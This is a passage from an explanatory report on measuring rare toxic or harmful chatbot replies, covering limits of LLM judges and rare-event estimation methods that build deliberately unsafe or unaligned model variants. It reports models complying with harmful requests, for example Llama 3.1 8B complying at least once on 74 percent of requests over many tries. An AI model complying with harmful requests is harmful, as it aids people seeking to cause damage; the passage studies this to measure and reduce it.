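where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The best possible method is a weighted form of prediction-powered inference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends an r² of at least 0.4, which in its simulations made each human label worth about 1.5.

Dorner and colleagues show that r² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the tested model succeeds. Using the judge then reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half. In a toxicity test, the model succeeds when its reply is harmless. If 99.9 percent of a chatbot's replies are harmless, this limit applies unless the judge agrees with people on more than 99.9 percent of them. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with people on 99.9 percent, so a judge must make fewer mistakes than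 that to exceed the limit.

This explains the results for PPI++ in the previous section. There, 2 percent of replies were toxic and the first judge was wrong about 4 percent, so the limit of 2 applied, and 500 human labels were worth about 680. The better judge was wrong about only 0.6 percent. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes e times as many mistakes as the tested model, with e below 1, the limit rises from 2 to 2/e. Here e is 0.3, so the limit is about 6.7. With this judge, 500 labels were worth about 1,650, or 3.3 times as many.

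In their experiments, the gain was often well below two. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it exceeded two only when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 chose between chatbot answers, the gain came close to two for some models but never reached it. These models are now old, but the proof does not depend on which models the tester uses.

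A tester can get around the limit by breaking one of its assumptions. Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped on MMLU. The gain slightly exceeded two for a model about 5 percentage points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for models at least as good as the judge. Dorner and colleagues also point out that the limit may not hold where judging is much easier than the task. But most chatbots avoid insults easily, so the judge still has to be right more than 99.9 percent of the time, even if insults seem easy to recognize.

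Using the judge's verdicts to choose which replies people read can help more. In the earlier example, 250 labels on flagged replies and 250 on passed ones gave a standard error of 0.33 points, about the same as 1,800 random labels would give. Each label was therefore worth about 3.6 random ones, whereas the same judge could at most double the effective size of a random sample. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives formulas for dividing a budget between human and judge ratings, based on how well one predicts the other.

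### Estimating rare toxicity from smaller samples

Several recent methods estimate rare behavior by making it common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal activations, sample replies from it, and give each reply a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

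The average weight, counting harmless replies as zero, estimates how often the original model gives a harmful reply. Suppose the original gives a particular toxic reply once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it once in 10. Among 500 replies from the unsafe version, that reply appears about 50 times, each with a weight of 0.001. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. In tests with harmful requests, this technique, called importance sampling, matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

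Angell and colleagues also asked five models the same 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but with 74 percent at least once in 10,000 tries. It looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B up to about 1,000 tries per request, and less safe after that. The true share may be well below 74 percent, because a single false alarm from the StrongREJECT judge in 10,000 tries is enough to count a request as complied with. Importance sampling doesn't remove this problem, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's replies, rightly or wrongly.

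Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, estimates failure rates using the difference between a model before and after safety fine-tuning. It reverses that change and exaggerates it until failures are common, then uses those failures to estimate the original rate. In the code example, 124 of 1,024 outputs from the exaggerated model contained the flaw. The probabilities of the words in those 124 outputs show how quickly the failure rate falls as the exaggeration decreases, so a single batch is enough to estimate the rates for the model before and after fine-tuning. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. ALE can estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000 from about 1,000 labeled outputs, few enough for people to label by hand.

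For still rarer events, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain a copy of the model to make the event more likely. They tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For the simplest kind, whether particular tokens appear, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at probabilities below one in 10 million. But its estimates could still be far off. For such events on GPT-2, 95 percent of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. The researchers used artificial events and small models, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, because they needed to know the true probabilities.

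Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many replies, use the model's internal activations to predict which beginnings are most likely to lead to the rare event, and draw more samples from those. This avoids creating a second model. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) looks for difficult inputs instead of unusual replies. It found that the remaining failures on nearly solved benchmarks are concentrated in certain kinds of question, so it samples these more heavily and then corrects for the oversampling.

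These methods could make rare toxicity much less work to measure, but most require access to the model's word probabilities or internal activations, which outside testers often lack. They can also miss some kinds of toxicity. If half of a chatbot's toxic replies are open insults and half are quiet contempt, and the altered version produces almost only insults, most estimates will be about half the true rate, and testers won't be able to detect the error from the sample. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes a way of scoring such methods that can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

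An accurate rate for one message may also be of little help in estimating the rates for others. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. They had some success using a set of tested requests to predict the average and worst risk for new ones. Jones and colleagues made similar forecasts, which underestimated the worst risk in 34 percent of cases. Their method assumes that users' messages come from the same distribution as the test messages, so a forecast can fail if users find a new way to provoke the chatbot.
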